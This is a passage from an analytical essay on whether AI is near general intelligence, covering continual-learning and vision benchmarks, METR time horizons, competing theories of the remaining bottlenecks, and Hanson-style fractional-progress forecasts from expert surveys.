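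Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each problem. Their gain score is the share of the possible improvement that experience supplied:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier attempts left in the prompt, gained 25.4 per cent. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, cost twice as much to run with GPT-5.4 and gained 8.6 per cent.

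Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures support this only in part. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2 per cent and plain history 20.1 per cent, at almost the same cost. Mem0 is also ahead of plain history on gain for that model on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which scores the runs slightly differently. The results do show that no memory system had a large advantage.

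Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Some adapted quickly within one version of a task but lost most of the benefit when the version changed. Experience clearly helped in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in studies of patient survival, where correlations seemed to mislead the agents. *ContinualSkillBench*, which arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, similarly found that working through them in order generally helped, but by very different amounts for different models and fields.

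Nobody yet knows what a person would score, so a gain of 25 per cent may not be as low as it sounds. Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of the tasks. The sequences are short, with 12 to 120 problems each, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's parameters. The leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems, which use models older than GPT-6 Astra.

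*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models on tasks closer to office work. People in the relevant professions wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

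This exam measures the ability to do long jobs in general more than continual learning in particular. Opus 5 passed the first level of 86 per cent of the tasks and the fifth level of 23 per cent. A single failure ends the task and all the later levels count as failed, so the pass rate can't rise from one level to the next. Among the tasks where Opus 5 reached the second, third, fourth and fifth levels, it passed those levels 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of the time. It didn't get steadily worse, although the tasks in which it got that far were probably the easier ones. A more capable model would also clear more levels even if it were no better at learning.

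### Is continual learning a major bottleneck?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said it would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

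With the year almost over, the public tests don't show a solution. Douglas's forecast looks wrong unless a company has one it hasn't released. Amodei's statement is harder to judge because he gave no date and didn't describe the evidence. The tests don't contradict him, since they mostly measure methods that use notes and long prompts, and a method that changes the model's parameters might do much better.

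Others think the problem matters less than Patel does. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world without continual learning. Mowshowitz's argument is easier to support, since coding agents already do a great deal of valuable work with fixed parameters, but it is about economic effects. A system that couldn't get better at a job over six months could be enormously useful and still lack an ability that almost every employee has.

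### Sample efficiency, video, planning and reliability

**Sample efficiency** is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Somebody who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about three billion words in 70 years, and GPT-3's training text was roughly 70 times as long. Learning by trial and error can take even more experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, first imitated 971,000 human games, which is about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and only then started practising against itself. However, a trained model can now learn some new tasks very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the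 levels. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so this is a fair comparison of how fast each learns it, but it doesn't show that the model's original training has become efficient.

**Learning from video** is difficult because video has no equivalent of words. GPT-3 can give a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. A tiny grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. Most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, don't matter. One approach, used by V-JEPA, is to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of the pixels. Dupoux and colleagues list V-JEPA among the methods for learning intuitive physics. Hassabis is encouraged by video generators such as Google's Veo, which can produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic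 movement and so must have captured something about how liquids and objects behave, though he says the physics isn't fully accurate. Researchers have no agreed score for how much a model has learned about the world from video, and a convincing clip doesn't show that the model could predict the results of its own actions.

**Hierarchical planning** means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still. Hassabis's example is someone who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. No benchmark isolates this ability, but tests of long professional jobs depend on it. The best score Snorkel AI lists for one such test, Agents' Last Exam V1.1, is 47.5 per cent, by GPT-6.2 Astra. The score is only a rough measure of planning, because an agent can also fail a job by misreading a file or miscalculating.

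**Reliability** is the ability to get things right nearly every time. Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models proved economically disappointing, his guess would be that they were too unreliable, so people still had to check everything. Small error rates add up over a long job. A level in *Continual Learning Exam* has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them. An agent that met each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, would pass a quarter of such levels. At 99 per cent, it would pass 76 per cent. With one try per level, Opus 5 finished a fifth of the tasks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the exam's automatic grader disagreed with people on about 3 per cent of requirements, and wrongly failing one requirement is enough to fail good work.

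These measurements show that language models have made progress on at least some of the sceptic's six problems, contrary to the claim that they have made none. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up. That is progress on generalisation and on one kind of sample efficiency, and Astra is a language model, though it was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Planning has also improved a great deal since GPT-3. Continual learning has improved less. Agents get better results with experience, but the experience doesn't change the model.

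The sceptic could reply that better scores don't show that the underlying scientific problems are solved. That reply is reasonable for continual learning and the cost of training, where the original limitation remains. It would support the claim that the six problems are unsolved, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody has made progress on them.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think no fundamental problems remain. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the release began "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men run companies that profit from the belief that AGI has arrived, and neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. AGI Society, a research association, therefore compared Astra's results with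 tests of general intelligence that researchers had already proposed.

Some of those results are very strong. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that keeps its reasoning from one request to the next. The second figure supports the view that nothing fundamental is missing, because ordinary software raised the score almost to 100 per cent without any change to the model. The difference between the two scores also shows how much a system loses when it can't keep what it has worked out, and this fix lasts only as long as the saved reasoning does.

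Astra did less well on tests closer to everyday work. OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves long tasks on a computer, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores are impressive for hard tests, but an employee who failed two jobs in five would need a lot of supervision. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. AGI Society points out that this is evidence more about OpenAI's research in general than about Astra, because abilities spread across several systems don't make any one of them general.

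Astra had no direct results on many of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other tests require a body. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, answered Huang with a list of ten varied tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Succeeding at eight of them would count as strong evidence of generality.

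AGI Society notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and the ARC Prize Foundation warns that even a perfect score on its own test wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI. So no one can refute Huang and Brockman without first choosing a definition. If AGI means doing a broad range of tasks set by someone else about as well as an educated adult, they have a serious case. If it means being able to do everything people can, including getting better at a job over months, the results so far don't support them. Hassabis uses the second kind of definition, and a month after their statements he still estimated that AGI was two to three years away.

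## Do the remaining problems cluster in one area?

The remaining problems could cluster in two senses. Failures might be concentrated in one domain, such as vision or physical action, or failures in many domains might share one underlying cause, such as poor sample efficiency. Failures in the same domain may still each need a separate solution, while solving a shared cause would fix all the failures it produces.

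Clustering reduces the number of breakthroughs needed only if the problems share a cause, because one idea could then solve them all. If they only share a domain, such as vision, researchers know where to look but not how many ideas they will need. Most of the evidence is about domains, because it's much easier to see which questions a model gets wrong than to find out why.

### Errors on easy questions are mostly visual

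In November 2026 Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple text and image questions covering 20 basic abilities. In one example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model must list in order the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer both a question and slight variants of it correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

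The 73 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions depend on a picture. If half did, models would be 2.7 times as likely to get a picture question wrong as a text question, but if 73 per cent did, they would be equally likely to get either wrong. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably over-represents whatever models used to be bad at. The best models also make few errors. If the same share held for a model that got 97 per cent of the 544 questions right, vision would account for about 12 wrong answers.

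Models do much worse than people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian. The Russian site iXBT described it in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The test asks 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 per cent. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent, and the median was 30.9 per cent. The testers analysed over 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94 per cent to vision and 5 per cent to logic. Giving models more computation didn't help, and sometimes made them less accurate.

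Scale Labs concludes that more reasoning can't make up for architectural limits in how models see. The results support the claim that more reasoning doesn't overcome these limits, but they don't show that the limits are architectural, since a lack of suitable training data could produce the same errors. It is also hard to separate seeing from understanding in these tasks. To tell who is in charge of a room, you have to know which glances and postures matter. A model that gets this wrong may have failed to detect those cues, or it may not have learned that they matter.

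### Vision is more than one problem

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Across the models, 57.1 per cent of failures came from misreading the picture, 35.5 per cent from faulty reasoning and 7.4 per cent from mistakes in interacting with the screen. The most common single error was misjudging depth, which caused 152 failures, or about 40 per cent. Even on tasks that required reasoning about how an object would look when rotated or folded, misreading the picture caused 35 of the 63 failures. Letting models look again after each move didn't solve the problem, because they also misread the results of their own actions.

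*FlowBench* (2026) found almost the opposite. On spatial questions about real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, even with little reasoning. On relational questions, such as which object is closer, it scored 94.2 per cent and people scored 87.2 per cent. On threshold questions, such as how many objects are near something, it scored 85.6 per cent and people scored 71.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People still beat every base model on simulated scenes.

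So the same model can judge distances in real scenes better than people do, yet misjudge depth in a puzzle and do far worse than people at noticing social cues. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another vision test, divides vision into seven categories and 21 subcategories, including reading text, tracking movement and telling similar things apart. We can't tell from these categories how many ideas vision needs, because one better training method might improve all 21 subcategories. But vision could still be several problems, even if it is called the bottleneck. Some of the errors may not be vision problems, because many apparent failures of perception in the benchmark's early trials came from badly specified questions.

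### GPT-5's missing points

To tell whether vision is a bigger gap than memory or reasoning, we need a test that covers all three, such as the ten-ability scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 a score of 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Some knowledge of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nothing |
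| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nothing |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound; most of images and video; part of combining senses |
| Long-term storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding false recall; some fluency |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning; half of perception; some image and video generation |
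| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, musical judgement, telling speech sounds apart, some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

GPT-5 was missing 43 points, and the main cluster depends on how we group them. The three kinds of memory account for 22 points, just over half. Six of those are for working memory, and GPT-5 lost all six on tasks involving images, sounds or combining different senses. It had full marks for working memory with text. If we count those six with the ten it lost for vision and hearing, images and sound account for 16 points, the same as the rest of memory. Several of the speed tests also require a model to look or listen quickly, so some of the seven points lost for speed could belong with images and sound too, which would make that the main cluster.

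The same scores can therefore support either conclusion. They also depend on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability ten points to reward breadth, and say that other weightings would be reasonable. If hearing were worth five points and memory forty, the scores would change even though GPT-5 had not. Under any weighting, GPT-5's gaps were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storage. The profile dates from 2025, and models have since improved at adapting to unfamiliar tasks, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

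### How far behind are the weak domains?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares domains by how long a task a model can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR assumes that success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* measures how much harder longer tasks are. On METR's own software and research tasks, *β* averages about 0.6. A model with a 100-minute horizon would then succeed on about 65 per cent of 50-minute tasks and 35 per cent of 200-minute tasks.

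METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across nine benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was a little under two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, doubled only about every 20 months.

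These results count against vision being the single barrier. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, models received pictures of the screen. In WebArena, the other, they received the structure of the web page as text, but their horizons were still about 50 times shorter than in other domains, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. METR mentions poor mouse control as another possible cause, because OSWorld's developers had traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. That wouldn't explain the WebArena results either. Mouse control also seems to be a smaller problem now, since every click and drag in *TuringSpace* landed where the model intended, although its tasks are different.

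METR found no domain in which progress had clearly slowed, so a domain that was far behind in 2025 wasn't necessarily stuck. However, OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison, and METR had no task-by-task results for it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR also notes that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes similar exponential trends at different levels and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

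### Can developers repeat the task?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel proposed a common cause for slow progress in some domains. He notes that computer use improved more slowly than programming, although both are easy to check. Anyone can see, for example, whether a model ordered the right item from a shop. Patel argues that for fast progress a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from exactly the same starting point. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature, but they can't have a thousand agents practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

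Models are sample inefficient in training, meaning they need many attempts to learn, and part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a lawyer wins half of a certain type of case, and a new way of opening the argument would raise that to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, you would need to see about 1,600 cases argued each way. A developer can run 3,200 programming attempts very quickly, but no lawyer argues that many comparable cases in a career. People learn from far fewer because they can often see which argument the judge disliked and why, as well as who won. Patel thinks AI will need a similar ability to learn from scarce, ambiguous experience to win elections or build companies, since those attempts take years and nobody can rerun them.

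He expects computer use to improve soon. Developers can build copies of Gmail, Slack and other common programs for agents to practise on, and models can build the copies themselves as they get better at programming. If this works, computer use mainly needs engineering, and Patel's underlying problem would remain in the domains that nobody can copy. GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that computer use was still improving, though they don't show whether practice on copied programs was the reason.

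Patel's explanation works less well for vision. A developer can show a model the same neon sign as many times as they like, and the answer takes no time to check. By his reasoning, models should have become good at such questions quickly. Perhaps developers hadn't tried very hard, because there is more money in programming. Google says that leading models made significant progress on its exam in the six months before the exam was released, which would fit with earlier neglect. But if neglect explains some of the failures in vision, sample inefficiency isn't needed to explain them. Patel himself mentions other obstacles to computer use, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining and the amount of context that video takes up.

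### Learning from experience, or acting in the world?

Others see the inability to learn during use as the main problem. Kriuk traces most of the problems on his list to a failure to adapt without human help. A system that learned during use could become more reliable by correcting its own habits and better at planning by seeing which plans failed. Patel largely agrees, and argues that the most valuable training information appears only once a model is at work, when it can learn how an organisation really operates and what its own common mistakes are.

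Continual learning is closely related to sample efficiency. An employee may see a particular kind of crisis only once. A model that needed 10,000 examples to learn anything would get very little from that experience, even if it could store it perfectly. So useful continual learning depends on sample efficiency, at least for rare events. The reverse isn't true, because a model could learn efficiently in training and still have its parameters frozen afterwards. One breakthrough might therefore ease both problems without completely solving either.

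A third candidate is action in the physical world. In this view, people understand space, cause and effect, and even abstract ideas partly through having a body. The depth errors in *TuringSpace* are roughly what you'd expect from a system with no experience of reaching for objects. But GPT-6 Astra's results on *FlowBench* show that a model without a body can judge some spatial relations in real scenes better than people can, so a body can't be necessary for all spatial understanding.

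Robotics may be another example of Patel's problem. A robot that drops a cup needs time and usually some help before it can try again, and a thousand robots cost far more than a thousand copies of a program. Good simulators help, but only with the parts of the world they reproduce accurately. If the difficulty of making many attempts is the main reason for slow progress, robotics is an especially serious case of the same problem, and a method of learning from few attempts would help in both robotics and law.

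### A map of what depends on what

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, looked for shared causes more systematically. They wanted early warnings of big advances, and reasoned that some abilities unlock many others. They started with a list of 34 limitations, from grammar and common sense to continual learning. The list came from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, who each named the main limitations keeping machine learning from high-level machine intelligence. Cremer and Whittlestone define this as average adult performance on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require.

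They then drew arrows from each ability to those that seemed to depend on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows would be a "canary", because progress on it would signal that other advances were on the way. They found three candidates:

- **Abstract representations**, which let a system separate the parts of what it observes and attach symbols to them. Cremer and Whittlestone thought these supported grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
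- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and update later. This would support continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old information, drawing analogies and acting in environments where rewards come late.
- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. On the map this leads on to reasoning about causes.

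If the map is right, a few causes account for a much larger number of symptoms. Mathematics and grammar have since improved enormously while continual learning has lagged behind, which fits the idea that these skills have different prerequisites. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that kept its reasoning between requests, which gives some support to the link between memory and acting in unfamiliar environments. The map's arrow from memory to late-reward environments implies such an improvement, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again.

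But "flexible memory" is vague enough to make the map hard to refute. If notes and a long prompt count as flexible memory, models have had much of it for years and should have made more progress on continual learning. If only lasting changes to the parameters count, models have learned to draw analogies and explore unfamiliar games without it, although the map makes it a prerequisite for both. The evidence behind the arrows is also thin. The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves to illustrate a method they wanted larger groups of experts to use, and they call the result far from definitive.

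### The case against a single cause

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that no single advance can produce AGI, because its requirements belong to different levels of description. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to propose 23 requirements in eight groups. He argues that none of them reduces to any other.

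Bakshi takes his idea of reduction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Economists can state general laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or entries in a database. These have no physical property in common that other things lack, so you can't translate the laws of economics into laws of physics. Bakshi thinks the requirements of intelligence are related in much the same way. If so, improving a model's architecture doesn't automatically improve its ability to follow legal rules or to deal with people whose interests conflict with its own.

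Bakshi may be right that the requirements need different vocabularies and still be wrong about the number of breakthroughs. Electronics can't explain the laws of banking, publishing or medicine, but the computer changed all three. Similarly, pretraining on text gave GPT-3 some ability in translation, arithmetic and trivia, though no one had first shown that these were one ability at a deeper level. To rule out a single solution, Bakshi would have to show that the requirements need different mechanisms, not just different vocabularies.

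One of Bakshi's own examples, symbol grounding, counts against his view, because a single solution would benefit four fields. Symbol grounding is the requirement that a system's symbols connect to something in the world besides other symbols. Bakshi notes that AI researchers want it for understanding, anthropologists think human concepts grow out of bodily experience, lawyers need it in a witness, and economists need it for markets to work.

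Bakshi's method may also make the requirements look more independent than they are. He began with 30 and merged those that he could derive from others or that didn't belong to a distinct level, so the remaining 23 are separate partly because of how he selected them. He acknowledges that some of the 23 will prove reducible to others or be solved by systems already in development, and he examines only six in depth. His argument is stronger as a warning against assuming that one missing ingredient explains everything, since most proposed common causes have not yet been shown to do so.

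### Does fixing one gap narrow the others?

A practical way to compare these hypotheses is to find a method that fixes one gap and check whether it also narrows gaps it wasn't designed for. If sample inefficiency is the common cause, a model that can learn from ten attempts should get better at unfamiliar office software, robotics and work like negotiation, without separate training for each. If progress depends only on having something to practise on, practising on copies of Gmail and Slack should improve computer use but do little for negotiation. If Bakshi is right, a large improvement at one level should leave performance at the others nearly unchanged.

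Reasoning training is the best recent example of one method helping with several problems. It helped models with hard questions and also improved their planning and tool use, which people had listed as separate problems, though some of that improvement came from additional training on tools.

The gains from extra reasoning didn't carry over nearly as well to vision, as results on *Humanity's First Exam* and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* suggest. A model that misreads a picture can reason for another 4,000 tokens without correcting the mistake.

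This training also did not supply long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, which predates the training, and GPT-5, which had it. GPT-5 gained seven points for reasoning and six for mathematics but none for storage. OpenAI changed a lot between the two models, so the gains may have several causes, but none of those changes gave the model a lasting memory.

Judging by the effects of reasoning training, the remaining problems seem to form at least three separate clusters: reasoning, perception and lasting memory. That is evidence against both the idea that better reasoning would fix everything and the idea that every item on the lists is a separate problem. Perception and memory could still share a deeper cause, since reasoning training wasn't designed to make models learn from fewer examples. Someone who develops a method for that could test it on a database task from *Continual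 Learning Bench*, a depth puzzle and a program the model has never used. If the method improved results on all three, the list of remaining problems would be much shorter than it looks, but if it helped only with the task it was built for, the other two would still need new ideas.

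## Can we tell what fraction of the distance has been covered?

Lists of missing abilities only help if people can name what is missing. Another approach is to ask experienced researchers how far their field has come, and extrapolate. Robin Hanson, an economist who had researched AI from 1985 to 1993, proposed this in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. He had just attended a conference on probability in AI, his old specialty. He guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference who had been in the field as long roughly agreed.

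### Hanson's method

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same rate, the whole journey takes *T*/*f* years. So:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{T}{f} - T$$

If AI research covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate. If it covered only 5%, the rest would take 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

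He called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how long things have taken so far instead of on a plan of the remaining steps. One advantage over counting fundamental problems is that the forecaster doesn't need to know what the problems are. The forecast even covers problems nobody has thought of yet, provided they take about as long to solve as the earlier ones.

Hanson kept asking people until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10 per cent for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20 per cent for language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping, which implies almost 2,000 more years at that rate. Boi Faltings said his field, constraint satisfaction, had already passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years before,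 because people looking back can redefine a field to include only what has gone well.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later applied the formula to these answers. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's roughly 15 experts. This is exactly what a 5 per cent answer given in 2012 produces, since it implies 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

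### A larger survey gave a much shorter time

Experts who gave a date directly usually expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed possible reasons for the mismatch. Hanson's sample was small and might have included unusually slow fields. He asked his questions in conversation and the answers agreed with his own view, so he may have influenced them. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Either question might also be so hard that the answers are meaningless.

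Grace and her colleagues then asked researchers both kinds of question in one survey, described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They asked each machine-learning researcher to consider where their area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. The researchers then estimated what fraction of the distance from the starting point to human level the area had covered. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out the four that put the area at or beyond human level.

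| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

In the same survey, researchers asked directly how long it would take to reach an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 40 years from 2016, which is also 36 years from 2020. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the median was 90 years when the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead.

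Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the fractions implied a still shorter median of 19 years, which would be 2042. At a constant rate, the seven years between the surveys should have reduced the 40 years only to 33. The appendix gives the formula as time divided by fraction, without subtracting the years already worked. If they used it, the result is about five years too long for a typical respondent, who had worked in the area for five years.

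### Why do veterans seem so much more pessimistic?

The 2016 researchers with at least 20 years' experience implied a wait about six times as long as those with under ten. One explanation is that progress sped up, so the veterans' average includes slow early years that the newcomers never saw. In that case, the newcomers' figure is the better guide if the faster pace lasts, and the worse one if it was temporary.

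Another explanation is that newcomers may overrate the advances they have lived through because they never saw the earlier ones that looked just as exciting at the time. Veterans may also work in different areas from newcomers. Some of Hanson's experts worked in fields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no respondent to the 2016 survey named as their own.

There were also only eight veterans. Even if they were a random sample of all veterans in machine learning, a 93 per cent confidence interval for the median would run from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. Replacing two or three of them could have changed the 142-year figure a great deal.

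A rough calculation suggests that respondents with very different lengths of experience may have said their field had covered nearly the same fraction of the distance. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent had been working for six years. Someone with six years' experience whose answer implied 40 more years must have said about 13 per cent. Someone with exactly 20 years' experience whose answer implied 146 more (142 from 2020) must have said 12 per cent.

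If both were describing the same field, practically all of the veteran's twenty years of progress would have come in the last six. That could be true, since deep learning took off in 2012. But people may also tend to say that their field has come about an eighth of the way, however long they have been watching it. The formula would then give everyone seven times their own career length, or 42 years for the newcomer and 140 for the veteran. These figures are close to the actual medians, but this is only a rough check because the medians come from different people in different subfields.

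The 2023 survey gives this second reading some support. When Grace and colleagues asked directly for a date, respondents' time in the field had no significant effect on when they expected human-level AI. Veterans would presumably have given later dates if they really believed progress was several times slower.

### What acceleration does to the estimate

In 2016, 67 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first. In 2023 the figures were 60 and 17 per cent. Hanson's formula leaves out acceleration, which can matter more than the fraction of the distance covered.

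Suppose that progress in the second half of the *T* years was *r* times as great as in the first, and that the pace goes on changing in the same way. Then, for any *r* other than 1:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{T}{2}\,\log_r\!\left(1 + \frac{r^2 - 1}{f}\right) - T$$

A field that has covered 10 per cent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years has 180 years left at a constant rate. It has about 72 years left if each decade brings 20 per cent more progress than the one before, and about 30 if progress doubles every decade. If each decade brings 10 per cent less progress than the one before, the field never gets past about 53 per cent. Two of Hanson's experts did report a slowdown.

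If progress doubles every decade, lowering the fraction from 10 to 5 per cent adds only ten years to the wait. So the answer depends mostly on *r*, which we can't calculate from the surveys. Researchers said which half had faster progress but not how much faster, and nobody knows whether the change will continue.

A constant rate isn't a neutral assumption either. Critics of the 372-year figure have pointed out that the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents were judging. If steady progress needs computing power to keep growing at that rate, 372 more years of progress would require an increase by a factor of about 10^56. That would be vastly more computation than the whole evolution of animal brains is likely to have involved, and evolution produced human intelligence. The objection is strong if computing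 power drives progress, but much weaker if progress depends on ideas that no amount of computing would supply.

### How the old answers have held up

We can now check some of the subfield estimates. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20 per cent for language implied human level in 2093. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10 per cent, also listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), implied 2196. Two specialists in the same field therefore differed by about a century. Both dates look far too late, because language models can already read, write and answer questions well enough for most practical purposes.

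Kautz also said that progress had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. This proved more useful than his 10 per cent figure, but Hanson's formula doesn't use it.

We can't tell what Cardie got wrong, even now that we know how things turned out, because there is no independent record of how far along language processing was in 2013. The field may have covered 20 per cent of the distance in 20 years and the other 80 per cent in the next 12, at almost seven times the pace. Or it may have been much further along in 2013 than she thought.

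Progress in vision is harder to judge. At the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a system that wrote sentences describing short, simple videos. Human judges considered 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and thought only 7.9 per cent described something worth mentioning. He called that "actually pretty impressive", given the difficulty of the problem. Today GPT-6 Astra beats people at some spatial questions about real scenes, but gets little more than half the questions right on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Computer vision has clearly improved a lot, but it hasn't reached human level in general. Depending on the test, one could say it has covered a little over half the distance to human level, or all of it.

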